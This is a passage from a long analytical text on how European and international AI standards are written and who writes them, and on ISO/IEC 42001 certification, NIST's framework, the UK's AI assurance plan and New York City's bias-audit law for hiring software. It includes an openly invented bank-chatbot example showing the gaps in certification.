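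When the working group finishes a European draft, the draft goes out to public enquiry, and anyone in a member country can comment through the national body. The group works through the comments, and then the national bodies hold a formal vote. SC 42 follows a similar path from working draft to committee draft to draft international standard. Under ISO's rules, a draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Consumer groups, trade unions and other organisations can attend JTC 21 as partners, read drafts and submit comments, but cannot vote.

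Many European standards are international standards under a European number. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted from the IEC. A company that wants to influence the European rules can therefore start at SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI.

### Why a harmonised standard carries legal weight

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" in general terms and left the details to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a *harmonised standard*. According to the Commission's request for the AI standards, a high-risk AI system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may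 comply in another way, but it must then show for itself that its system meets all of those requirements, so most will follow the standard.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses this method for high-risk systems, including software for hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Companies that sell hiring software must examine their data for bias and reduce what they find, but the Act does not state how much bias is too much. It also requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without giving a threshold. The standards have to fill these gaps. *Standardised bias?*, by the legal scholars Davis and Schmidt (2025), describes a dilemma that some commentators see here. The standards bodies can settle such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek agreement among parties whose interests conflict, which may be impossible.

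The Commission's request of May 2023 covered ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It did not cover jobs, inequality or the environment, which are all prominent in the international principles. JTC 21 is working on guidelines for the environmental impact of AI, but outside the request. Lawmakers and Commission officials, not the companies on the committee, set the limits of the request before drafting began.

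The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025, summarises two EU Court of Justice rulings on harmonised standards. In 2016 the Court held that the Commission must carry out "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. In 2024 it confirmed that harmonised standards form part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Neither ruling settled whether the public may know who wrote the standards.

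### Corporate Europe Observatory's count

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore made its own list. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, it identified 143 people:

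| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European companies had a single representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each. IBM counts here as a corporation, but it also runs one of the largest consulting businesses. The table therefore understates the presence of firms that sell AI advice.

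The group also examined three national mirror committees. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) puts the share of experts representing corporate interests at 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. These figures are more reliable than the count for JTC 21 because the three national bodies publish their participants.

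The researchers looked for JTC 21 members mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as involved. They could not confirm every membership, and they knew that some members do not advertise theirs. They saw no reason to expect a bias, but there may be one, because consultants have a commercial reason to mention the committee in a public profile and civil servants have much less reason to do so.

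The list is also incomplete. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200, including all 143 on the list, the combined share from corporations and consultancies would range from 39%, if none of the missing 57 came from either, to 68%, if all of them did. The count therefore cannot prove that business had a majority, although the Commission acknowledged at the time that industry had one.

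A year later, in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission gave a different account, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The questionnaire showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the reply does not give the number of respondents.

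The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. The campaigners' count includes small specialist firms as well as global networks under "consultancies", and a consultant who works alone could reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire. If the 29 uncategorised people were all officials or independents, reclassifying seven of the 24 consultants as independents would turn a business majority of 55% into a minority.

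In the United States, by contrast, the government published the names of the organisations that joined its AI Safety Institute Consortium. The institute, then part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members to help develop guidance on testing AI and managing its risks. Members included Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte, EY, IBM and KPMG, as well as AI developers, universities and campaign groups. However, outsiders could not see what each firm contributed. The guidance has no legal effect comparable to that of a harmonised standard.

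### Whom the consultants speak for

Deloitte and EY each had several representatives at JTC 21. In a meeting, the other participants hear only a speaker's name and country, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Anonymous sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations pay consultants to speak in the national bodies of countries where the corporations have no office, but the report identifies no such contract.

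The evidence that multinationals coordinate their own employees is better. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert from one company defend a comment by a colleague in another country's delegation. An anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Neither account shows how often such coordination happens. A hired consultant could do the same less visibly.

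A consultancy also has its own interests. Suppose a working group must choose between two requirements for hiring software. One obliges the developer to document how it manages the risk of bias and to review the process every year. The other sets a maximum difference in error rates on a specified test. The first would create regular work for firms that draft policies and audit processes, while the second would create more work for testing laboratories. A consultant could sincerely prefer the first because it resembles what their firm already does well. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that standards bodies tend to focus on processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

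The Commission has used outside consultants to check whether draft standards meet the law, and EY did this work for earlier standards. If EY had also checked the AI standards, it would have been assessing texts from a committee on which its own people sat, while also working for companies in the industry. When the campaigners asked about this, the Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards.

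Its own officials will do so instead. About a dozen of them held a trial review of all the drafts in February 2025, using the checklist written for the outside consultants. The checklist requires that tests be reproducible and that a standard regulate a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. A standard that met both conditions would let outsiders with access to the system repeat its tests, much like the repeat samples in Gujarat.

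The Commission hired consultancies to support the drafting of a separate voluntary code for general-purpose AI models. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that in June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and other campaign groups were preparing a complaint about those firms' conflicts of interest.

### The replies and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commission defended industry's role as a practical necessity, because standards are highly technical and companies have much of the expertise and are the main users of the standards. It added that more civil society experts were taking part than in work on other product safety laws. It said that participant lists and minutes exist but that data protection and copyright prevent their release. It also said that anyone interested can apply to join through a national body. But joining takes money and time. A participant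 from a non-profit told the campaigners that just getting access to documents had taken nine months.

CEN and CENELEC answered in an annex to the Commission's reply. Under their rules, working documents stay within the participating bodies, but every draft goes to a public enquiry before the vote. They added that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI work, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

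In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and secure a better balance of interests. It suggested adopting the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

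The Commission rejected that model. A ban on conflicts would exclude every company that sells AI systems, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts but a much weaker one to disclosing them, since a Deloitte consultant could name the client who paid for the work and keep their seat. The Commission also argued that releasing drafts or minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, and that there was no overriding public interest in seeing them because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard. It said that the platform where the committee keeps its documents shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

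In a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work, but she wanted to know what legal means it had to require more openness. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her decision of 25 November. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the standards meaningfully before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions for how to do so.

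Efforts to widen participation had begun well before the complaint. EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The EU pays them annual grants for all their standards work, averaging €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. ETUC and Small Business Standards started JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness in January 2023. In 2025, ANEC used foundation money to recruit nine consumer experts from eight countries and train them to take part in the work. The environmental organisation, ECOS, seems mostly to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions, which is unsurprising given what the Commission asked for.

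### From attendance to influence

These counts do not show that any firm changed a standard. The best-documented attempt concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a Microsoft employee was its editor at both SC 42 and JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to make ISO/IEC 42001 the quality management standard for the AI Act.

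The push largely failed. Experts at JTC 21 objected that the international text covers an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. The Commission ruled the text unsuitable, partly because of its approach to risk. JTC 21 then began its own standard, prEN 18286, and agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping only what fitted.

Microsoft's side still gained something, because the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year and the European experts started from an existing document. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, thinks companies' main advantage comes from supplying the first draft. A working group often opens with a call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can offer it. But an editor also has to record what the group agrees, and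 no public record shows which clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 came from Microsoft. The case shows most clearly that a company can edit a standard and still lose when a regulator has the power to refuse the text.

No regulator has that power at SC 42. The expert who described the push said that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the standard's notion of risk until JTC 21 considered it for use under a law. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of its working groups. More than a third of the drafts on JTC 21's list closely resembled international standards. Seven of those international standards had a named editor, and six of the seven editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. This makes influence through SC 42 more plausible than influence through sheer numbers in Europe.

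Larger organizations do not always have more formal power, either. Small Business Standards, which has no vote, convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The group's drafts are also the closest to what consultancies sell.

The case that consultancies shaped the text is much weaker than the case about Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory names no clause, comment or editor from Deloitte or EY. Their representatives may have been decisive, or they may have attended mostly to learn early what clients would need. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people actually follow the work and at most five write. To find out whether any of those five are consultants, an outsider would need the drafting record and the name of each expert's employer. Publishing the formal comments on a draft would not be enough,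 because national bodies submit them under the country's name.

### Where the European standards stand

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but when JTC 21 held its plenary in Copenhagen that November, with around 200 registered participants, only one of the drafts the Commission had requested, on quality management, had reached public enquiry. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes where the others stood that December. The editors of the risk management draft were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The cybersecurity team was rewriting its text after the Commission had found it inadequate. The data quality group was asking for more contributions, and the bias standard, on which a hiring company would depend most, still had no working draft.

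People close to the work disagree about why the standards are late. Some of the campaigners' sources suspected that large technology companies were content with delay because it kept the work at the international level. Commission officials told the Copenhagen meeting that the main problem was a shortage of technical expertise. If the officials are right, limiting the number of company experts would delay the standards further unless someone paid for other experts to replace them.

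By February 2026 the Official Journal had cited no harmonised standard for the AI Act, so companies could not yet gain the presumption of conformity by following one. The Commission was considering guidance to fill the gap, and the EU later postponed the duties that the standards support. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still described CEN and CENELEC as "tasked with developing" the standards, which suggests the work was unfinished.

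The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standardisation since 2012, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). As they negotiate it, Parliament and the member states could legally require committee members to disclose their employers and clients, which the Ombudsman has no power to do.

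## Certificates and assurance reports, 2023–2026

Companies could get a certificate for their handling of AI without waiting for the European standards. In December 2023 ISO and the IEC published SC 42's ISO/IEC 42001, the first management system standard for AI. As with ISO 14001, organisations set their own targets. Consultancies could now sell preparation for an audit that a separate firm would carry out.

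### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Organisations of any size that build, sell or use AI can apply the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). It shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with the standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those will recognise most of it.

The organisation first works out what its AI systems are for and what role it plays, for example as developer or customer. It lists the people and bodies with an interest in those systems and decides which of their requirements to address. It also sets the scope of the management system, which may cover only part of the organisation, so anyone shown a certificate should check the scope first.

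Senior managers then adopt an AI policy, provide resources and make someone responsible for reporting on how the system performs. The policy must commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. It does not have to rule out any use of AI, and the organisation shows it to outsiders only "as appropriate".

Planning is the core of the standard. The organisation sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its risks against them and decides how to treat each one. It also carries out an *AI system impact assessment*, a documented study of how a system may affect individuals, groups and societies. It then chooses *controls* to treat the risks. A control is any policy, device or practice that maintains or changes a risk. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and the stages of a system's life. The organisation may drop controls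 from this list or add its own. It records which controls it considers necessary in a *statement of applicability* and justifies each inclusion or exclusion.

The organisation then runs and monitors the controls, audits itself, has senior managers review the results, and corrects what went wrong. An outside firm may do the internal audit, so consultancies can sell that service too.

The standard sets no maximum error rate and prescribes no test of a model. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a scoring method for AI risk, points out that the standard also has no technical classification of the ways AI fails. According to a note in the standard, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". An organisation that wants to know whether its controls work has to design its own measurements.

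### Who checks the certifiers

Specific rules for the auditors came 19 months later, in July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006. It adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The additions concern the certifiers' competence, consistency and reliability (IEC, 2025). The British standards body, BSI, says in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that auditors need their own competence criteria because this certification market is new.

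The general standard already forbids certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems, which keeps the firm that prepares a client separate from the firm that certifies it. This rule is stricter than any that applied to Arthur Andersen before 2002. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and can choose a different one next time.

National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. UKAS, the British body, was still developing its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 when the UK government published its plans for AI assurance in September 2025. Once in place, accreditation adds a layer to what Michael Power calls the "control of control": UKAS examines the certifier, the certifier examines the company's management system, and the management system is supposed to keep the AI under control.

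### The NIST framework

The main American equivalent comes without a certificate. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that sorts the work into four functions:

- *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and the amount of risk the organisation will tolerate.
- *Map* establishes what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect.
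- *Measure* covers testing and monitoring, including tests of accuracy, safety, security and bias.
- *Manage* covers decisions about which risks to treat first, and the response when something fails.

The order of the functions matters to some extent. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that an organisation has to define its risk tolerance under Govern before it can interpret the results from Measure. A test that finds a 2% error rate is little help to a company that hasn't decided how many errors it can accept. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI.

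NIST's framework calls for testing the AI system itself more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. But nobody certifies companies against it, so a company can call itself "aligned with NIST" after doing a lot of testing or very little, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### A bank certifies its chatbot

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot, built on another company's model, that handles 60,000 customer conversations a month. A large business client asks for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it will renew its contract. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

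The bank first pays a consultancy for a *gap assessment*. The consultants interview staff, compare the bank's practices with the standard and report what is missing, such as an AI policy or a procedure for model updates. They can do this without testing the chatbot. They have an incentive to find many gaps because they can sell the work of closing them.

The bank hires the same consultants to run workshops, which produce a *risk register* and an impact assessment. The register lists an owner, a likelihood score and a severity score for each risk. The impact assessment names customers in financial difficulty as a vulnerable group. Someone scores bad advice to these customers as "unlikely" because staff remember few complaints. That score is a guess, because nobody has measured how often the chatbot gives such advice.

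Next the bank chooses its controls, and the consultancy drafts the statement of applicability for a further fee. To catch wrong answers, staff will review 100 random conversations a month and alert a manager if more than five contain a serious error. Nobody has tested whether this review would detect the problem in the register. Suppose 1% of conversations come from customers who cannot pay a bill, and the chatbot steers half of them to an expensive overdraft instead of the hardship team. That would affect 300 customers a month but only 0.5% of all conversations, so a sample of 100 would contain no such case about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61) and would almost never contain more than five.

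A second consultancy does the internal audit and reports that the monthly reviews took place. It has checked the reviewers' paperwork, but not whether they would recognise bad advice.

The bank then pays a certification body for a two-stage audit, which is the usual arrangement according to *ISO 42001 explained*, a page by the certifier DQS. In the first stage, the auditors read the documents and report on whether the bank is ready. In the second, they interview staff, sample the records and list any nonconformities in an audit report. They find that staff skipped the August review, and the bank corrects this. They do not test the chatbot's advice, and the standard sets no error rate to test it against.

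The bank gets its *certificate*, which names the bank, the standard and the scope. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes such certificates as typically lasting three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The bank pays for these audits too. Two months later, the supplier replaces the model behind the chatbot. The certificate remains valid as long as the bank follows its own procedure for updates, even if nobody has tested the new model with a customer who can't pay.

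Nobody lied, and the bank corrected the one lapse that the auditors found. The concern for customers in difficulty passes the first two parts of the survival test, because the bank named it and attached a procedure to it. A banking regulator with the power to demand the conversations could check the rest, but the business client and a customer who got the bad advice see only the certificate.

The missing test would not cost much. The bank could write 299 realistic conversations with customers in difficulty and have experts judge the replies. If the chatbot handled all of them properly, the bank could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such conversations (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05), provided the test cases resemble the real ones. A chatbot that fails half the time would probably fail at least one of the first five. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes certificates of roughly this kind, with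 a published sampling method, so that anyone with access to the system can repeat the test and confirm or refute the certificate. It adds that someone with a legitimate claim to decide must first set the acceptable failure rate, which statistics can't determine.

### What the firms sell

Some companies do the preparation themselves. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics company, applied ISO/IEC 42001 to an AI assistant for its staff. The company began by matching the requirements to its existing management systems, especially the one for information security, and also defined metrics for monitoring the assistant's performance. The standard can therefore lead a willing company to measure how its AI performs.

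Consultancies and AI developers have also obtained certificates, including Infosys in 2024 and the AI developer Anthropic in January 2025. A consultancy's certificate shows clients that the firm has been through the process, but it isn't evidence that the firm's advice is good. Nor does an AI developer's certificate provide evidence about a particular model.

Accounting firms can offer an assurance report instead, which could in principle fill the gap in the bank's certificate. If the bank claimed that its chatbot gave bad advice in fewer than 1% of hardship conversations, an accounting firm could sample those conversations and give a conclusion on that specific claim.

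In June 2025 the trade site Consultancy.uk, summarising Financial Times reports, wrote in *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025) that all four large accounting networks were developing AI assurance services. It reported that PwC's British firm was closest to a launch. Marc Bena, the firm's chief technology officer for audit, said that it already checked some clients' AI tools, including the accuracy of chatbots and signs of bias. The bank's auditors did not do this work. But the service is voluntary, so the client decides which claim to make and who may read the report. For example, a bank that suspected a problem with hardship cases could ask for assurance only on average accuracy.

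The article also questioned the firms' independence, because they have partnerships with many of the largest AI suppliers. A firm that is paid to install a supplier's models has a reason to assess them leniently, even if it does no financial auditing. The report's comparison with the firms' earlier move into environmental and social reporting seems apt, since they also started selling that assurance partly because they expected regulation to follow.

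Ema, Sato and colleagues, whose Tokyo study group included three employees of Deloitte's Japanese firm, had already warned in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) that people use "AI audit" for different things without noticing. They separated audits of an AI system from audits of the controls at the organisation that provides it. The obstacles they listed included mismatched expectations about what an audit assures and the lack of any incentive for companies to undergo one.

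### The UK's plan for assurance

The British government sees AI assurance as a growth industry. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the market and puts their gross value added (roughly, the value of what they produce minus what they buy in) at £1.01 billion in 2024. It estimates that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption, which would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. It also gives an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the size of the market evidently depends on which companies one counts. Independent third parties make up a fairly small part of the market, and much of the rest is AI developers checking their own products.

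According to the roadmap, some certificates for people who assess AI already exist, but their quality is hard to judge and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of them. The government also cites World Privacy Forum research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. Assessors told officials that clients often don't provide the information needed for an assessment, sometimes because they fear exposing trade secrets and sometimes because they never recorded it.

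Officials considered three remedies: certifying individual assessors, certifying particular methods such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. They chose to start with individuals. Good methods are still emerging, so certifying one now might imply a consensus that does not exist, and firms' services vary too much for a single set of requirements. A consortium is to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information assessors need. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, but left the certification of AI products out of the plan. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that by June 2026 the professional body BCS was leading the work to develop a profession and techUK itself was heading the industry advisory group.

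Better-trained assessors would help, particularly if they could recognise bad advice to a customer in debt. But the pollution auditors in Gujarat were also qualified, and many still filed false readings while the plants chose and paid them. The British plan does not change who chooses and pays assessors. It also does not require any company to hire an assessor or give one access to its systems, although the government says it will look for ways to implement good practice on information sharing.

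### Two notions of risk

In Europe, the debate was over whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support compliance with the AI Act. ISO/IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), slides for a public webinar, compares the two definitions and lists further mismatches: the standard focuses on the organisation, contains few firm requirements and leaves technical gaps. The Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance.

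The Commission put the objection more bluntly in a written reply to Corporate Europe Observatory. It said that ISO understands risk as organisational risk, whereas the Act refers to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The bank's chatbot shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the 300 badly advised customers each pay £40 in avoidable charges, and ten of them complain and get their money back. The customers lose £11,600 a month between them. The bank loses £400 in refunds but keeps the £11,600, so a risk manager who looked only at the bank's objectives might not record a problem at all. (The Act would not require the bank to fix this particular chatbot. It generally treats chatbots as a matter of telling people they are talking to a machine, and reserves its strict duties for uses such as deciding who gets credit.)

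The Commission's description is slightly unfair to the standard, which does require an assessment of the impact on individuals and societies. The bank had to write down that customers in difficulty might suffer, but the standard lets the bank decide how much of that suffering to accept. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, an annex with extra controls could not fix this, because the difference is whose risk the company is managing.

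By contrast, *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (2024) calls the standard and related SC 42 texts strong candidates for European adoption because they match the existing international certification system. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds the standard "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act but suggests that a European text could reuse some of the standard's clauses.

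Europe ended up with two standards. On 13 March 2026 CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard. ETUC had explained the month before that nobody intended to harmonise it under the AI Act, so a certificate brings no presumption of legal compliance. The rival text, prEN 18286, failed its first vote in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments. After a second vote closed in June, a Luxembourg government list by Portail Qualité included it among the published standards, though CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), marked it as not harmonised.

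The European text is also a standard for running an organisation, so the dispute was not only about processes versus products. The October 2025 draft defines quality as compliance with the Act, has sections on reporting serious incidents and monitoring systems after sale, and describes how to consult people whose rights a system may affect. It also has a section on environmental sustainability, which the Commission's request left out. JTC 21 is putting accuracy and robustness in a separate standard. A company that sells high-risk AI in Europe may now want ISO/IEC 42001 for its customers and EN 18286 for legal compliance, and a consultancy can offer to help with both.

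### The case for certifying processes

Defenders of management system certificates can cite the Commission's own slides, which quote the Blue Guide, its handbook on product law. According to the guide, product quality depends on manufacturing quality, which in many cases depends on the quality of testing, and so on up to the bodies that supervise the testers. The AI Act also requires a quality management system for high-risk AI. A company that has no list of its AI systems can't test them, and one that has put nobody in charge of a chatbot will probably be slow to fix it.

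Processes also stay useful for longer than test results. The results of the bank's 299 test conversations would apply to only one version of one model, which the supplier replaced after two months. If the bank had a procedure requiring staff to repeat the test after every update, that procedure would still be useful years later.

Certification also scales more easily than testing. A bank, a hospital and a logistics company need different tests, each designed by people who know the field, but an auditor can apply the same clauses to all three and to thousands of other firms. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) argues that a company with an existing management system can add one for AI with minimal effort. That makes certification feasible for firms that would never commission a study of their models, though a system that is so easy to add may also change very little.

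*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that because audits and certificates are usually public, companies have an incentive to improve in order to win the trust of customers and investors. This is only partly true of ISO/IEC 42001, because the certificate is public but the audit report normally stays with the client. Customers and investors can therefore reward a company for passing the audit, but not for doing better than the minimum.

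These arguments show that sound processes are almost necessary for safe AI. They do not show that a certificate can replace testing, and some defenders of certification accept this. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), which calls certification a cornerstone of credibility, recommends one certificate for the management system and another for the product. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes keeping the ordinary audit but adding a separate diagnosis of the system's security to each finding, because conformity with the standard does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure.

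It is unknown whether certified firms have fewer AI failures, because no published study appears to have compared them with similar uncertified firms. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in AI applications, calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. At least some of the early empirical work relies on experts' opinions of the standard's benefits rather than counts of failures.

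A proper comparison of certified and uncertified companies would be difficult. Companies seldom publish their AI failures, and they do not agree on what counts as one. Careful companies may also be more likely to seek a certificate, as may companies that mostly want the badge. Research on ISO 14001 has had this problem for years. If 2% of companies had a serious AI failure each year and certification halved that, a one-year study would need about 2,300 certified firms and as many uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Insurers may find out whether certification reduces failures before researchers do, because they will see claims from both kinds of firm. techUK reports that insurers have begun to consider assurance when deciding what to cover.

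## What happened when the law required outside audits, 2023–2026

A company that buys an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a voluntary assurance report chooses whether to hire an assessor, what the assessor examines and who sees the result. Two laws removed some of these choices. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software and publish the results. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to commission a yearly audit of their compliance with the act. Under both laws, the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

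### What New York employers must calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for a job or promotion. An employer in the city may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

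The auditor compares candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. The four-fifths rule compares this ratio with 0.8, but the city sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with Local Law 144 as fully as one that publishes 1.0, although the first may be liable under federal discrimination law.

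Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

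The law also leaves out age and disability. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer may rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool, or on "test data" if there is too little real data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

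### Few employers published an audit

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits the law required, looking where job applicants would. They spent up to half an hour per employer, checking its website and its profiles on job sites. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers that had openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

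Nobody outside the companies knows how many of them the law covered, so the 5% figure can't be read as a compliance rate. The law applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software could reach opposite answers about whether the law covers them, depending on how each describes its hiring process, and a job seeker has no formal way to challenge either answer. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, used a tool outside its scope, or used no tool at all.

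They also asked the employers directly. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs in order to comply. The law therefore had an effect there, though possibly not the one the city wanted. The sample consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates or offer sought-after internships, so the results could be different for employers such as warehouses and restaurants.

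Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Not posting may have been sound legal advice. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 over a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but we would expect this pattern if they had.

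### What was in the published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The results were less flattering than in the earlier sample: 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. (This doesn't contradict the figure of nine in 386, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one low one to count.)

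The larger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, some candidates had not given their race or sex, and in several the unknown candidates far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *n* people in a group applied and the tool selected *s* of them, and a further *x* applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

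s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.90. Suppose another 50 applicants left the question about their sex blank. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 45 / 150, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.60. If they were all women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. Where the audits disclosed enough to do this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

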